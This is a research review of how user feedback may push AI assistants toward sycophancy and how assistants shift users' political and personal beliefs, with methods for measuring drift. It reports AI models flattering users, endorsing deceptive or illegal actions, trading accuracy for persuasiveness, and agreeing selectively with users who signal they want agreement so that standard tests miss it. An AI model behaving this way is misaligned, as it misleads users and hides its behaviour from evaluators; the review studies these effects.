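What a language model learns from feedback depends on what people reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided much of the early evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote several replies to people who believed common misconceptions, then scored the replies with the reward model used for Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher than a basic truthful one 95% of the time. It usually scored a more helpful truthful reply higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

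Human raters also tended to prefer the helpful truthful replies, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Users who do may find a correction less welcome, which is one reason to expect more pressure towards agreement from users than from hired raters.

More recent work on rating data finds a weaker and less consistent effect. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, that many pairs were tied, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training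 on such data would make an assistant warmer but would teach it unjustified agreement only in some areas.

Experiments that ask people directly have had conflicting results. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models when discussing conflicts with others. The study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of about 9% in rated quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say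 it gave the most useful advice.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants did not prefer a more sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise rated an ordinary assistant about as highly as sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. They did give an assistant designed to be objective a lower score for respect, 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. But they didn't talk longer with the strongly sycophantic assistant, exchanging 3.3 messages on average compared with 3.6 with the objective one.

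These results are compatible if people dislike being challenged but gain little from more agreement than an ordinary assistant offers. User feedback would then put strong pressure on a blunt assistant to agree more, but only weak pressure on one that is already agreeable. That would limit how sycophantic assistants could become, though today's assistants may not have reached the limit. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was more flattering than the previous version, and users in the A/B test still preferred it.

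People can approve of a political answer for reasons other than agreeing with it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. On every issue, at least one answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both liberals and conservatives. A developer could therefore use ratings to make answers more balanced by rewarding approval from whichever side likes an answer less. Rewarding average approval would not have that effect, because a larger or more enthusiastic group could outweigh the other.

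### How noisy is real feedback?

Real users are also much less orderly than simulated ones. They press the wrong button, rate the topic instead of the answer, or never say what was wrong. If such errors are random, they weaken the pressure without changing its direction. If half of all ratings have nothing to do with the answer, a two-point gap in approval between the wealth-tax answers shrinks to one point, and telling the versions apart takes four times as many ratings. A popular assistant could still collect that many.

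Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from ordinary conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using people's replies to answers, such as requests for clarification, as a training signal helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is better than it looks. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user had complained about an answer or corrected it, and asked two models to revise the answer with and without seeing the feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, and the smaller model in 26% without it and 53% with it. These rates are approximate, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic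 scoring of real conversations.

Only 48% of the feedback in the study would have applied to anybody who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when somebody asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. Training one model on all of it teaches the model some people's tastes as though everyone shared them. In cases where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Replacing users with AI judges would therefore remove some of the pressure to please, but also some information that only the users have.

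Errors in the same direction do more damage than random ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small models that worked on shopping or customer-service tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. One version judged success from the simulated users' reactions and wrongly counted polite thanks as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, the more failures a model had trained on, the worse it ended up (rank correlation −0.81).

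In the customer-service task, an improved version interpreted customers' reactions correctly, but the customers could not see whether the work had been done. As a result, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Someone who asks an assistant how much a wealth tax would raise often can't check the answer either, and in that case her thumbs-up rewards an answer that sounds right.

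### Is sycophancy rising?

The available measurements don't show sycophancy increasing from one generation of models to the next, as we would expect if user feedback were steadily making assistants more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise among leading models since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where a higher score is worse. The middle generation was clearly but modestly more sycophantic than the first, and the next returned to roughly the original level.

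Anthropic's own tests suggest a small improvement. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports the company's figures from about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60.

Assistants still agree with people a great deal, though the level doesn't seem to be rising. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, including when these involved deception or breaking the law.

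A flat trend is good evidence against runaway sycophancy in the behaviour these tests measure. It is weaker evidence of how strong the pressure from users is, because developers now test for sycophancy and train against it, which may roughly offset that pressure. Standard tests also missed the targeted behaviour in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A model that had learned to agree only with users who show they want agreement could score well on a test whose questions contain no such signs.

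## What assistants do to their users' beliefs

Even if user feedback slants an assistant's answers, public opinion moves only if those answers change what people believe. There is good evidence that a conversation with a language model can change minds, though much of it comes from models instructed to persuade. Researchers know less about ordinary use, and very little about how users whose beliefs have changed affect later models.

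### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some participants then discussed a statement with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. The researchers compared these participants' opinions after the conversations with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

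The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The shift was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Reading a 200-word message from a model had roughly 70% of the effect of talking to it. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points.

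Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This is a direct influence incentive, because the score is the predicted change in belief. The table compares this method with others, including two applied to open models, whose weights anyone can download.

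| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Open models: pick replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Use GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Tell Llama-3.1-405B to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

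The largest gain in persuasion came from OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, and the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI probably went back to the March 2025 version after withdrawing the sycophantic April update. User feedback may or may not have helped make the March version more persuasive.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but their false claims don't seem to be why they were persuasive. Llama was no more persuasive when it made things up. A likelier explanation is that a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate.

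In a related set of experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. According to Science in Poland, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* puts the shift towards Trump at 1.51 points. In both reports, the shift towards Trump was the smaller of the two.

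The effects were larger, up to 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. David Rand, who worked on both the UK study and the election experiments, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten people in those two countries changed how they intended to vote. Scientific American reports that many participants still felt the influence a month later.

These results are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how much ordinary assistants change beliefs. The models argued for one side throughout, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

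People do ask chatbots about politics, however. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. Up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote, and 62% of these users considered chatbots politically neutral. Seeing chatbots as neutral may make people easier to persuade. In an experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. People would not resist a chatbot in this way if its slant was too slight for them to notice.

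### Slants that nobody requested

The assistant in the wealth-tax example has no instructions to persuade anyone. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike by 65,000 Seattle workers and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read a factually accurate summary by GPT-4o, which was given either no political instructions or instructions to take a liberal or conservative perspective.

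Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The deliberately liberal summaries raised it to 3.67 and the conservative ones lowered it to 3.36. GPT-4o's default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, and about the same effect as switching on X's ranking algorithm.

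The evidence for the default effect is fairly weak. With about 480 readers for each version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. When a study this size detects a smaller effect, it often overestimates it, so the true effect may well be below 0.14. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group. These groups were smaller, but a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in any of them.

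The experiment suggests that GPT-4o's summaries led readers further left than Wikipedia's did, but it can't show how far either was from neutral. The researchers also didn't trace the source of GPT-4o's framing, so user feedback may have had nothing to do with it. Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test whether they compound, because everyone read just two summaries and answered straight afterwards.

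A writing assistant can influence people's opinions just by suggesting text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

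*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they considered. They could feel in control of every sentence and still end up with a one-sided selection of ideas. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and in both studies the researchers chose the assistant's slant. Still, an assistant could plausibly influence people this way even if they would reject an open argument.

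### Learning about politics from a chatbot

An assistant can also make its users' beliefs more accurate. In a randomized experiment, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from Mistral. Before and after, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

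Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and chatbots worked about as well for this as search engines. The estimated difference between the two was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13), compared with a gain from research of 0.26 on the same scale. The gain from chatbots could have been up to about a third smaller or half larger than the gain from search engines. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, averaging 18 minutes compared with 20.

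In the experiment, people's opinions on the topics they researched moved in a progressive direction by about the same amount whichever tool they used. If the researchers had studied only chatbot users, they might have attributed to the chatbots a shift that came from reading about the subject.

In a second experiment with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had instructions to be sycophantic, to be persuasive, or neither. The instructions made no measurable difference to what people believed. This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects may have cancelled out. The participants were also looking things up, not debating an opinion, and may have paid more attention to the facts than to the model's conclusions.

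### Hearing that you were right

Personal conflicts are a harder test because people can't look up who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which others had judged them at fault, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

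After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

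People said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions. If they did as they said, the model that made them more certain they were right would also have done better in an A/B test of return visits.

However, the experiments can't show whether the sycophantic model changed anyone's mind, because the other model disapproved of what the person had done and every group received AI advice. The critical model might account for the whole difference by making people reconsider, while the sycophantic one left them as sure of themselves as before. Cheng and colleagues looked for a neutral reply but found that people often took neutrality as approval. The comparison is still relevant to developers because the sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

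The same paper's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, is almost certainly a difference of 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 49%. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was an average of 48% higher. That would put the models at about 87% if it means percentage points, or 58% if it means a relative increase. The second set of questions consisted of posts by users whom an online community had voted to be in the wrong, so the researchers counted the human rate as zero, which makes a relative increase impossible to calculate. The models sided with those users 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

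### Agreeable advice that moderates people

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing comparison group, people who made decisions without talking to an AI. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation. After saying which way they leaned, participants either talked for up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one, or had no AI conversation.

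Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant narrowed that gap by 0.22. The more sycophantic version raised the share of considerations that supported the person's own leaning from 62% to 77%, and the gap was about 1.0, statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a conversation.

Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart. The opposite held in 25 of the 30 decisions. The only borderline result in the predicted direction was for a decision about how much to pay for coffee. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants, so familiarity with assistants didn't make them more susceptible. Participants also rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable.

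Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary assistant helped because it mentioned things people had overlooked. Someone who leans towards an option has probably thought of reasons for it, so one new reason against it may count for more than several familiar ones in favour. That would also explain why accuracy rose on questions with a correct answer. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, which is evidence that the assistant didn't merely confuse them.

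Participants in this experiment had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, and people may be more attached to views they have held for years. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarized political issues. In that study, standard models had no effect on attitudes, but deliberately sycophantic or challenging models sometimes did.

### How the results fit together

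Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each experiment used as a baseline.

| Study | What the model did | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for one side | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 towards that side |
| Shu and colleagues | Summarized history | Wikipedia | 0.14 standard deviations more liberal |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Helped with research | Web search | No measurable difference |
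| Cheng and colleagues | Approved of the user's conduct | A disapproving model | 1.04 points out of 7 more convinced of being right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly supported the user's leaning | No conversation | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer |

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who talked to the more sycophantic model stayed closer to their original view than people who talked to the less sycophantic one. The two studies differ on what an ordinary assistant does compared with no assistant, which only Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

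An assistant's effect on a user's beliefs also depends on the subject. When a user asks about an investment, the assistant has the same description of it as the user and can point out a risk they missed, but it has only one side of the story if the question is about an argument between friends. The sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, even though this was most likely to change the user's mind.

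Several studies suggest that people respond more to the content of a model's answers than to their style. In the UK experiments, facts persuaded people better than stories did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right.

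If so, user feedback would affect opinion most by changing which facts and arguments an assistant includes. An assistant that gradually drops an argument users dislike could affect opinion more than one that starts with the case for a wealth tax but covers both sides fully. The order may have little effect, though none of these experiments tested it alone.

As a rough estimate, suppose feedback leads an assistant to include one extra claim in favour of the tax. If each claim shifts opinion by 0.3 points, as in the persuasion experiments, and 40% of the effect lasts a month, a shift of 0.12 points remains after a month. In the earlier example, one point moved 800,000 people in an electorate of 50 million across the midpoint, so 0.12 points would move about 96,000 if everyone had one such conversation, or about 12,000 if only 13% of voters did. The 0.3 figure is a correlation from conversations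 in which the model argued for one side, and a balanced answer might have less effect. No one knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would stop responding.

### Do changed users change later models?

All of this evidence concerns how assistants affect people. Qiu and colleagues studied the full feedback loop, in which people also affect assistants, using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

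In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system are all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as how much a wealth tax would raise. Each person collects independent evidence, which is noisy but right on average. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a combined estimate, and everyone learns from that. Neither side realizes that the other's estimate already includes its own, so both count the same evidence again and again. The group ends up with a false belief if

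$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. In the researchers' numerical tests, a product of 0.9 led the group to the truth, while at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

The product measures how strongly old evidence returns after passing from people to the AI and back. If it is below 1, the influence of old evidence fades and new evidence corrects the group's mistakes. If it is above 1, that influence grows faster than new evidence can arrive, and any error the group started with becomes permanent.

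Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each source less as a group grows, so tiny weights may not exceed the threshold even with millions of users. If the AI treated all its users together as one source, no more reliable than itself, and users discounted its answers even slightly, the product would stay below 1 however many users there were. The result therefore depends on how real systems and people weigh each other's opinions, which nobody has measured.

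The simulation used 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, in place of people. Each held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, consulted an "authority" that could see all the copies' opinions, and then updated its own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation shows that language models with these instructions will converge, but people have other sources of information and may be more stubborn.

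Only the third part of the study observed real users. It used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models for about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. They checked whether the trend in this variety turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could examine.

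Other results were less clear. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have started using a new version for different tasks. The records also show what people wrote about rather than what they believed, so someone could change their mind about abortion without changing the measure, or stop mentioning it while keeping the same opinion.

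A later model of writing style reaches a less alarming conclusion about feedback. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) assume that each writer has a preferred style but moves partway towards the AI's. Suppose one writer would naturally use a phrase in 20% of texts and another in 60%, while the AI uses it in 80%. If both writers move halfway towards a fixed AI, they end up using it in 50% and 70% of texts. If the AI instead keeps learning from both writers equally, it settles at their natural average of 40%, and they end up at 30% and 50%.

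The gap between the writers halves in both cases. Feedback changes only the style they converge towards, and here it brings that style closer to what the writers wanted. The loop stays under control because a fixed personal preference keeps pulling each writer back. In the model of false beliefs, by contrast, recycled evidence can outweigh everything a person learns independently. An AI that adapts to each writer can preserve differences that a shared one would reduce.

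The work by Thejaswi and colleagues is theoretical, with simulations on artificial data, and it concerns style rather than opinion. They cite real-world evidence for part of the process they describe, including studies in which AI help made people's writing more alike and a rise in words typical of AI in scientific papers. This evidence shows that models influence how people write, but not that the changed writing has altered a later model or that people who write alike have come to think alike.

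### The missing link to public opinion

No study appears to have linked training on user feedback to a measured change in public opinion. The persuasion experiments compared models with different instructions or training, but none compared an assistant trained on user feedback with an otherwise identical one trained without it. Even on the simpler question of how ordinary chatbot use affects attitudes, Luettgau and colleagues describe the evidence gathered outside experiments as "extremely sparse".

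Whether users' changed beliefs affect the models in turn is just as uncertain. The simulation of political sorting showed that models could diverge because people chose different assistants, even if nobody changed their mind. For a feedback loop to work through beliefs, people whom an assistant has persuaded must also rate answers differently afterward. Someone persuaded that a wealth tax would raise a lot of money, for example, would have to give higher ratings to answers that assume it would. That seems likely, given how people rate answers that contradict them, but no experiment has followed the same people from a change of mind to their later ratings.

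## How drift across a population could be measured

To find out whether user feedback moves public opinion, researchers would need to know how an assistant's answers and people's beliefs change over the same months, and whether the answers caused the change in belief. Five methods could each supply part of this information.

| Method | What it observes | Which condition it tests | Who could run it |
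|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model the same questions repeatedly | Answers to test questions | Whether answers move in a consistent direction | Anyone who can pay for access |
| Analysing real conversations in bulk | What users ask, what they are told and how they react | Whether reactions depend on opinions, and whether answers move consistently | The developer |
| Keeping random groups of users on different versions | Beliefs and ratings under each version | Whether answers change beliefs and later reactions | The developer, ideally with outsiders |
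| Surveying people who donate their chats | Each person's conversations and beliefs | Whether answers change beliefs | Universities and pollsters |
| Forecasting before release | Predicted changes in belief | None directly | The developer |

None of them shows by itself whether users' reactions influence training or releases. Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose about that.

### Asking the same questions every week

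Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that researchers should put the same political questions to many assistants every day or week and save the answers. Occasional audits aren't enough, because if nobody asked ChatGPT a question last month, researchers can't find out now how it would have answered then. With an archive, researchers could also look for slants that reviewers hadn't known to check for. In 2028, for example, they could check the order of paragraphs in answers from 2026, even if nobody had thought to do so before.

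Metaxa helped build an early version of such a monitor, called AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It covers 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that are heavily censored in China. The researchers matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles. Every two weeks, the program prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article, and counts how often they refuse.

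GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. OpenAI had already announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so the program can detect a known change. It also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20% while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills.

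The rise on abortion came from two articles, and the program requests each article only once per round. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion had also risen, so the researchers repeated some requests 100 times to check. The model refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that article in the regular rounds. A single request would miss a refusal rate like that about one time in four.

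Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased. The repeated requests support this, but the researchers had no comparable set of 100 requests from before the change. Searching many topics for changes also produces false alarms. If each of 421 topics had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 21 in every round. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level a week later, and they acknowledge that such data can't prove why a model changed.

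They now recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Dai and colleagues estimated that running every test once a week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, so repeating each question that often would cost roughly $170,000 to $360,000 a year. This is a lot for a university research group but very little for a company or a government.

AI Watchman counts refusals, so it would not detect a slant in answers about a wealth tax. Its refusal rate also leaves out some evasions, such as the cases where DeepSeek replaced an article's text on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position.

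A monitor for slant would have to ask ordinary questions, whose answers are much shorter than Wikipedia articles and so cost less to generate. Asking about 421 topics 23 times each would produce about 9,700 answers per round, roughly the number needed to distinguish 52% from 50%. This precision applies only to the average over all topics. For any single topic, 23 answers leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To compute the average, somebody would also have to decide which answers on policing or immigration lean the same way as putting tax revenue first.

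Test questions also miss much of what real users see. AI Watchman sends its requests through OpenAI's API, and Dai and colleagues could only approximate the ChatGPT app by combining those results with OpenAI's separate content filter. The requests also include no user history, so a model that had learned to tell particular users what they like to hear, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, could look neutral.

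### Counting patterns in real conversations

The developer can see what its assistant tells actual users. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which one language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, length and language. The system groups similar conversations, and another model summarizes each group, so that analysts can study broad patterns without reading individual chats. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) applied the system to millions of conversations with Claude to find out what work people use Claude for.

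A developer could record details of conversations that bear on drift, such as which side of an argument the assistant gave first, whether the user had already expressed an opinion, and whether they gave a thumbs-up. If supporters of a wealth tax gave a thumbs-up to answers that began with the revenue it would raise more often than opponents did, this would be direct evidence that people reward answers for suiting their views. The method would also cover answers shaped by an assistant's memory of the user, which test questions miss.

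Changes in the answers could reflect changes in who is asking. If many left-wing users joined in one month, the average answer might change even though the model hadn't. The developer could check for this by giving the same past questions to both versions of the model. A model used to label the answers may also share their slant and fail to detect it.

Conversations, such as those in the WildChat data, are also a poor record of belief. Someone who argues for the tax may just be practising for a debate.

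### Keeping some users on another version

A developer could measure a newer model's effect on users' beliefs by randomly keeping some users on an older model for several months and surveying both groups. That would show the combined effect of everything that differed between the versions. To isolate the effect of user feedback, the developer would have to train two versions in the same way, except that one left out users' ratings.

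Meta's experiment with heart reactions came close to this design, but it measured only users' reactions and the assistant's behaviour. Adding a survey would have shown whether the versions also affected what people believed.

The same experiment could test whether changed beliefs affect later ratings. At the end, both groups would rate the same two answers about the wealth tax. If the group whose assistant had more often put revenue first approved of such answers more than the other group did, its later feedback would push the model further toward giving them. No other method on the list tests this effect so directly.

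Given what Gauthier and colleagues found on X, the experiment should include people who are just starting to use an assistant. It would also need to follow people who quit. Users who dislike an outdated model may leave or switch to a competitor, and those who stay would no longer form random groups.

The experiment would miss any influence that both versions share, including a slant from the text they were first trained on. This matters little for measuring the effect of user feedback, but it would be a problem for a study of how assistants in general affect public opinion. Developers also have little commercial reason to run the experiment, since its most newsworthy result would be that their product changes people's politics.

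### Survey panels and the number of people they need

Suppose half the population supports a wealth tax and researchers want to detect a change of one percentage point. By the formula used earlier for ratings, two separate surveys would each need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5)}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}200$$

people. Most opinion polls question one or two thousand.

A panel, which surveys the same people each time, needs far fewer. Two separate samples differ partly because they contain different people. In a panel, anyone who gives the same answer twice adds nothing to the difference between the surveys, so only people who switch create noise. If *s* is the share who switch in either direction, the number needed is approximately

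$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s}{0.01^2}$$

With 10% switching, for example 5.5% towards the tax and 4.5% away from it, the panel needs about 7,800 people.

| Design | People needed to detect one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 39,200 in each |
| One panel, 20% switch answers | 15,700 |
| One panel, 10% switch answers | 7,800 |
| Two randomized groups, each surveyed twice, 10% switch answers | 15,700 in each |

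The last row is higher because an experiment compares the changes in two groups, and both changes contain noise.

Panels lose people, though. If a tenth drop out each month, only about half remain after six months, and those who stay may be unusually interested in politics. Answering the same question repeatedly can also make people think about it more.

The bigger problem is that the effect may be much smaller than one percentage point. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a change of 0.1 points takes 100 times as many people as detecting a change of one point. The earlier estimate for one extra claim in favour of the tax, about 96,000 voters out of 50 million, is 0.19 points. Detecting that would take more than 200,000 people, even in a panel where only 10% switched.

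In an experiment, participants who never ask about taxes dilute the effect further. If one in five asks about them, a one-point effect on those who ask averages 0.2 points across the group, and each group would need about 390,000 people. The developer could avoid most of this dilution by including only users who had asked about politics before the experiment began.

Surveys of a practical size can therefore rule out large shifts but not small ones. A panel of 7,800 has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If it found almost no change over a year, that would suggest assistants were not moving opinion by several points, unless something else had pushed it the other way. Drift of a tenth of a point a year would still be possible.

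### Linking surveys to donated chats

Researchers could ask members of an opinion panel to donate their exported chat histories, then compare each person's conversations with their survey answers from before and after them. Survey answers alone can't show what an assistant told anyone. Universities could do this without a developer's cooperation, although Metaxa and Engler want legislators to legally protect such research because some social media companies have taken legal action against researchers.

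Donated chats also contain a natural experiment. Because a model's answers vary by chance, two people who ask the same question about the tax may see the arguments in a different order. If people who saw the revenue argument first became more favourable to the tax than those who saw it later, then in a large enough sample neither chance nor differences between the two groups would be a likely explanation. The comparison would be less reliable if the assistant had a memory, because the order might then depend on what it had stored about the user.

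Most people would contribute only one or two relevant conversations, so the sample would have to be large. Donors may also trust researchers more than other users do, or have less to hide, and they can delete conversations before handing over the rest.

### Forecasting before release

Except for bulk analysis and test questions, these methods measure an effect after people have experienced it. A developer might instead forecast the effect, much as Carroll and colleagues proposed forecasting how a recommender would change its users' tastes.

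The simplest way to forecast the effect would be to give the old and new models the same questions, count the claims each makes for and against the tax, and estimate the effect on readers from the results of persuasion experiments. A reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick persuasive replies might give a better forecast. A developer could use such a model to flag a release whose answers would push people in one direction.

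The developer could also pay volunteers to read answers from one version or the other and then state their opinions. That would measure the immediate effect on real people, but the effect could easily be too small to detect, and it might not last. Forecasts of effects over several months would need checking against an experiment, and nobody has run one so far.

### Why a change is hard to attribute

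Suppose a panel survey finds that support for a wealth tax rose by three points in a year when millions of people started using assistants. A budget crisis could have caused the whole rise. Comparing users with non-users helps only if the news affects both groups equally, and the two groups may follow different news.

People also choose whether to use an assistant. If younger people use assistants more and were already coming to favour the tax, users' opinions will move faster even if the assistants have no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for every difference between users and non-users.

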